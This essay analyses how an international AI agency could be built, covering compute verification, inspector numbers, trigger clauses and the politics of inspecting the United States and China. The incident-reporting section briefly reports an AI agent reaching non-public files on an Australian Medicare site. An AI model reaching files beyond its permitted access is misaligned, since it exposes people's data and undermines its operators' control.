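OpenAI's founders, Belfield, Støre and Stubb all borrowed from the IAEA, but critics doubt that its approach suits AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and know roughly how much a bomb needs, but a trained model is a file that can be copied in minutes, and there is no agreed test score at which it becomes dangerous. The model may also be useful to millions of people, so governments can't treat possession as the offence.

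There is also a political difference, which may be harder to overcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left the five recognised nuclear powers largely outside its compulsory inspections, so the IAEA could strengthen safeguards in Japan or West Germany without requiring the superpowers to open their own weapons plants. An AI agency's compulsory inspections would have to cover the United States and China, because the most dangerous work happens there.

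Belfield replies that frontier AI also depends on scarce physical goods. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators could concentrate on five to ten developers. He estimates that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP may be possible by 2030 and would be hard to hide because it would draw about 5 gigawatts, comparable to the output of the largest nuclear plants. He adds that governments already regulate medicines, chemicals and weapons in similar ways, so the case doesn't rest on the nuclear precedent alone.

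This answer works well for training but less well for everything after it, because counting chips won't reveal a stolen copy of a finished model. Belfield concedes that his proposals lose much of their appeal if developers find much more efficient methods or learn to spread training across many sites, since either would let some training evade a compute limit. The answer also doesn't address the political difference, because refusing chips to other countries puts no pressure on the country that controls their export. The chemical weapons organisation is the better precedent for inspecting the strongest states. Its inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy their own stockpiles under a treaty that gave every member the same duties.

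## Which tasks need powers and money from the first day

People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" usually want it to do several jobs, and those jobs need different things at the start. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) lists eight functions and divides them among four possible bodies, each with its own main obstacle. Current proposals can be grouped into seven tasks, and four questions help to sort them. Is a partial version useful? Could the body gain legal access to sites, models or records later, without every member's consent? How long does it take to hire and train the staff? What happens if the United States or China stays out?

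The staffing times below are rough estimates from what comparable bodies needed.

| Task | Useful if partial? | Access later without every member's consent? | Time to staff | If a leading state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Yes | Needs none | Under six months | Still works |
| Shared standards | Yes | Needs none | Months | Works where other states control the market |
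| Incident reporting | Yes, with gaps | Yes, through national laws | Months | Loses most developers' own reports |
| Model testing | Yes | No, the developer's home state can block it | About a year | Mostly limited to released models |
| Verification of limits | As practice, hardly as reassurance | Only if the founding text allows it | Half a year to train, years to prepare | Fails |
| Joint development | Only above a minimum size | Needs none | Two to three years to build | Possible, but further behind |
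| Emergency halt | Hardly | Only if the founding text allows it | Months for a duty office | Others stop while it continues |

Verification and the emergency halt need their legal powers in the founding text. Joint development needs a lot of money but few powers, and model testing needs one guaranteed right. The other three tasks can start small.

### Assessment, standards and incident reports

The UN's scientific panel on AI produced its first report in about five months, despite American opposition. Its members review existing research, so they need no right to enter laboratories. Ho and colleagues expect such a panel to struggle with politics and with the limited research on advanced AI. A large founding budget would not solve the political problem and would ease the shortage of research only slowly.

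Shared standards are also useful before they are complete. A company can follow guidance on automated tests long before governments agree on how to test agents. The body that writes the standards needs no access, because national regulators put them into force, but few countries have such regulators yet. A former OECD official explains in IPS Journal that the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree on common rules, works because its members do roughly the same job in each country. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries can't investigate or sanction companies.

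Ho and colleagues worry that standards will fall behind the technology. A standards body should therefore start with a rule that lets a majority update them, because organisations that begin by deciding by consensus seldom move far from it.

An incident register is useful from its first entry, but a voluntary one would probably miss the worst cases, which developers have most reason to hide. Governments can require reporting through their own laws, one country at a time. Without the United States, the register would have to rely heavily on victims, who can still report a good deal. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics site, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. An Australian review later concluded that the agent had not accessed sensitive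 personal data.

The 400 scientists who proposed a register in October seem to have had gradual growth in mind. They asked developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments work towards a more formal system, according to a Reuters story relayed by the news agency Report.

### Model testing

Testing can start small, because one institute can learn something from testing one model, but getting access is hard. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and asks why two countries should have an assurance that the other 191 lack. He expects the current deals between laboratories and their host governments to become entrenched, because extending them will always be easier than building something multilateral.

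This argument applies Pierson's path dependence to AI. It is plausible, though Britain's brief loss of access in September suggests that the present deals are not very firm either. A founding text could give an agency the right to test any model above some threshold, even if it had staff for only two or three tests a year. If the agency sought that right later, the developer's home government could refuse it.

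Staff are less of a problem. The first national institutes ran their first joint test about a year after their governments announced them, and an agency could borrow their staff. Companies have also promised outside evaluators more access, though Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful.

If the United States stayed out, the agency could mainly test models that were already on sale or free to download. It might still find dangers, but too late to stop anyone from copying a downloadable model.

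### Verification of limits on development

Governments will limit their own developers only if they believe that rivals are obeying the same limits. A system that checks half of the large data centres can't give them much confidence.

Nuclear arms control offers more support for starting with a partial system. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, opened their intermediate-range missiles to inspection before their long-range ones. The weaker systems missed some serious violations, while the strongest have no known major failure. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system that has enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. That authority is hard to add later. To look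 for undeclared nuclear sites, the IAEA had to ask each state to accept the Additional Protocol, and states could refuse.

The state of the technology also favours strong rights at the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies) and could give some assurance with little preparation. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that tap data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined cheat could probably defeat these until researchers make substantial progress.

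Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, until the missing technology is available, physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for it. This makes a gentle start harder, because inspection would be most intrusive in its first years, when trust is lowest and people have to do checks that instruments could later do. It could become less intrusive after that.

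Belfield puts trial inspections in the fifth phase of his plan and limits them to the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. He notes that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control until the early 1970s, when the two sides agreed to rely on satellites and other intelligence instead. That compromise would work less well for AI, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't see what its chips are computing.

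Verification achieves little unless both leading states take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

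### How many inspectors?

The number of inspectors follows from four quantities:

$$\text{inspectors} = \frac{\text{sites} \times \text{visits a year} \times \text{inspector-days a visit}}{\text{field days a year per inspector}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty covers 200 data centres, that inspectors visit each one four times a year, that each visit takes ten inspector-days (five people for two days), and that each inspector can spend 100 days a year in the field. The agency then needs $200 \times 4 \times 10 = 8{,}000$ inspector-days a year, or 80 inspectors. The figure of 200 data centres is at least plausible, since Baker cites estimates from around 2023 of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide and presumes that far fewer hold the most advanced AI chips.

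| Assumption changed | Inspector-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 80 |
| Only the 50 largest sites | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 sites | 40,000 | 400 |
| Monthly visits | 24,000 | 240 |
| One visit a year of 70 to 140 inspector-days | 14,000 to 28,000 | 140 to 280 |
| Two inspectors at every site, every day | 146,000 | 1,460 |

The fifth row is modelled on a full stocktake at a large nuclear plant, which Baker says can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days. The last row matters most, because Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Replacing visits with a permanent presence multiplies the staff by 18.

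The base case is well within what governments have already managed. The chemical weapons organisation had 126 inspectors and assistants in service nine months after it opened. The AI agency's 800 visits a year would be more than three times the number of industry visits the chemical inspectors usually make, but well below the roughly 2,900 in-field inspections a year that Baker reports for the IAEA.

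Suppose also that each inspector needs three colleagues to do laboratory, office and legal work. At the chemical organisation's average of about €140,000 per staff member, a staff of 320 would cost about €45 million a year, less than 1% of the projected price of one leading AI cluster in 2026. Cost is therefore a weak reason to start without inspectors.

Checking the chips themselves may take surprisingly little labour. Baker gives a formula for random sampling. If sites hold $N$ chips and a serious violation would involve $M$ of them, the number to examine for a probability $p$ of finding at least one is

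$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)} .$$

If a violation involves 50,000 of 5 million chips, inspectors need to examine about 230 chips for a 90% chance of detecting it. If it involves only 5,000, they need to examine about 2,300, or three per visit in the base case. The formula assumes that inspectors can recognise a tampered chip and know where all the chips are. Finding a hidden data centre is a separate job, and the number of staff it needs is much harder to calculate with a formula.

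Chemical weapons inspectors trained for only about five months, but this followed four years of preparatory work on manuals and equipment. Nobody has written the equivalent manuals for AI. An AI agency would also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. If it copied the chemical organisation's seven-year limit on most jobs, it would have to replace 11 or 12 of its 80 inspectors every year.

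### Joint development

A joint AI laboratory needs no right to enter anyone's premises, but it does need a great deal of money. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project these hardware and training costs:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
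| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

If governments had raised enough in 2025 to buy that year's leading cluster, but the institution had taken three years to open, the money would have covered about a seventh of the price of the leading cluster of 2028. A large founding sum quickly falls behind the price of leading clusters, so a rule that raises contributions each year may matter more than the size of that sum.

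Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to build such a partnership without the United States or China. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues argue that clever methods can make up for some of the gap, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed when it came close to the leading models on a smaller budget.

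Whether a partial version is useful depends on its purpose. A laboratory slightly behind the leaders could free its members from depending on American or Chinese models. But it would do little to slow a race between those two countries, and might add another competitor.

### An emergency halt

National governments can already stop a model quickly. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Biometric Update reports that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The order was crude, but it worked because a single government had authority over the company.

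No international body has authority comparable to a power to order a halt. Wasil and colleagues say that the IAEA can only refer violators to the Security Council. An AI agency with the same limit would depend on a body where the United States and China both have a veto. Governments are also unlikely to create a power to order a halt once a crisis has begun, when each is wondering whether the others will comply. They would have to agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a halt, who decides, and how long it lasts.

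They would also have to decide what to stop. Scher and colleagues note that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, but their draft covers mainly training. The staff could be small, with some engineers and a few officials on duty day and night. But if one leading state stayed out, a halt would give it a head start, and the other would probably refuse to take part. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is therefore a more promising beginning than a power to order halts shared by 30 governments without frontier developers.

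### How fast institutions and AI change

The nuclear agency waited 13 years for the job of inspecting whole countries, and GATT's members waited 47 for binding rulings. AI systems have improved a great deal within a single year. Scher and colleagues point to the systems' growing ability to complete long tasks. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the length of task that models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the British institute, using a stricter 80% success rate, put the doubling time at 4.2 months.

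If AI's task length doubles every four months, a cautious round number, it would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the six to ten months that adjustments to the ozone treaties took to bind everyone. Those adjustments were the fastest legal change among the earlier cases. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI meets ten months apart, which would also allow roughly sixfold growth. Over the four years that the chemical treaty's preparatory commission worked, task length would double 12 times, growing by a factor of about 4,000.

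That last figure is not a forecast. The trend could slow, METR says its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and task length is not the same as danger. But even if progress slowed to one doubling a year, task length would double 13 times before a body that needed 13 years to gain its main powers had them.

Delay also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread to more places and fear that governments will build secret facilities. An inspectorate that opened in 2035 might therefore face much more hidden activity than one that opened in 2028, though better instruments should exist by then.

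### Would a shock shorten the wait?

Advocates of a small start can reply that governments move fast when frightened. The IPS Journal article cites two bodies that governments founded this way, the International Energy Agency, soon after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, in 1989 to fight money laundering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could prompt similar cooperation.

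These examples show that a shock can speed up agreement, but they are weaker evidence about inspecting great powers. The energy agency's founders were oil-importing allies, and the money-laundering task force has never had to inspect a superpower's secret laboratories. The Soviet Union came to support nuclear safeguards within a year of the missile crisis, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970.

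Governments also can't train inspectors or invent a tamper-proof sensor overnight after a shock. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that investment, pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the new devices will determine whether governments have a few immature options or many tested ones when they want them. The effect of a shock therefore depends on earlier preparation, and that preparation may go unused without a shock.

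Frightened governments may instead turn to national control. The incidents of 2026 produced an American order that took effect within hours, a voluntary accord in Washington and several international calls that carried no powers. This is weak evidence for fast institution-building, though no incident has yet caused deaths on the scale of the shocks that Baker and his co-authors have in mind.

### The case against a strong start

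The leading states may refuse. On 25 November 2026 a draft resolution on AI governance passed a UN committee with 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft dealt only with the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, so a treaty with inspectors would presumably face more opposition. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

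Sympathetic governments also have doubts. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the EU's own AI Act is sufficient for the risks of rogue systems. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Støre, one of the two leaders behind the September call, hoped the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 would take up the subject because they are more focused than the UN. Smaller groups could move faster, but the G7 excludes China.

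Early technical rules may also become outdated. A limit on training compute becomes less restrictive as methods improve, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, as much as two years of ordinary progress would. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which a training limit doesn't cover. Even if inspectors confirm that everyone obeys a rule, the rule may fail to reduce the danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat choosing the right rule as a separate and unsolved problem.

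An agency's information could also be abused. Spies and authoritarian governments would want to know where every large cluster is, what it is running and which researchers work there. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that an unregulated race is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That comparison depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is, and a government that doubts it will see mainly the treaty's drawbacks.

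The companies and states an agency regulates could also gain control of it. Its best inspectors would probably come from the few companies it inspects, and the leading states could use their votes to hold back competitors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest limiting checks to very large projects, protecting confidential data by technical means, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards belong in the founding text, because an agency's strongest members will have little reason to add them later. The fear of abuse therefore favors a narrow, detailed founding agreement over a vague one.

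### Powers that start at a trigger

A trigger clause is a middle option between a strong start and a weak one. It writes a power into the founding text but activates it only when a stated condition occurs. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a simple version, in which the 65th ratification released money and started inspector training. The September call that the President of Finland published has a weaker version, in which crossing a capability threshold would lead only to a meeting of states.

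The main advantage of inspections that start only after a trigger is that governments can agree to them without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. A government that thinks the danger is decades away can accept strict inspections because it expects them to start much later, while one that expects the danger soon gets inspections when they matter. The agreement is stable only if the sceptical governments can't leave as soon as they turn out to be wrong, so the notice period for withdrawal has to be longer than the time the agency needs to start work.

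Each kind of trigger has a weakness:

- A test score measures what matters most, but evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full ability, and developers gain from a low score.
- The size of a cluster or training run is easier to check, but the right number keeps falling.
- A serious incident is hard to dispute, but comes after the harm.

A treaty could use all three and let any one of them activate the powers.

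The trigger also has to fire early enough. If capability doubles every $D$ months and the agency needs $L$ months to become ready, the trigger should sit at a fraction

$$2^{-L/D}$$

of the level that worries governments. With a doubling time of four months, an agency that needs a year to hire and train people has to start at one-eighth of that level. An agency with trained staff and visas, ready in two months, can wait until about 70%. Keeping 80 inspectors on the payroll therefore makes the bargain easier for reluctant governments, since the strict rules apply later. The calculation treats capability as one smooth quantity, which it isn't, so a prudent treaty would leave a wide margin.

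A trigger clause also needs someone to declare that its condition has occurred. If members decide by consensus, a single government can block the power forever. A better rule would follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and many have not made the basic arrangements for receiving one. Institutions lose the ability to use powers they never practice, so a trigger clause would need yearly exercises and a budget from the first day.

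### Other designs between the two

A preparatory commission lets technical work start before a treaty takes effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, yet its preparatory commission runs a worldwide monitoring network, which Baker puts at 300 stations. However, on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, and Baker sees no sign that it will. An AI commission could write manuals, train a first group of inspectors and run Belfield's trial visits in countries that volunteer, but it could not check on countries that did not take part.

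Letting a majority tighten limits, as the ozone treaties do, suits thresholds that must change often. The United States and China would probably not accept being outvoted by states without frontier developers, so Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with those two alone, partly so that fewer governments have to agree to a change. Under the earlier toy assumption that each government has an 80% chance of favouring a change, two governments would both agree 64% of the time, far more often than twenty would. However, either of the two could veto any tightening.

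The OECD's anti-bribery convention has a milder rule for findings about a particular country. According to the IPS Journal article, members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so a state needs an ally to block a bad report about itself.

Scheduled renegotiation fits money, votes and membership better than technical limits. Founders who dislike a permanent agency may accept one that they must renew after five or six years, and Intelsat's interim agreements show that allies will sign quickly on those terms. But if the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a fixed limit becomes more than 200 times too loose in five years. The limit could instead fall by two-thirds every year unless members voted to stop it, much as the original Montreal Protocol scheduled its halving of CFCs. Governments would then have to agree to relax the limit, and it would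 keep tightening if they delayed.
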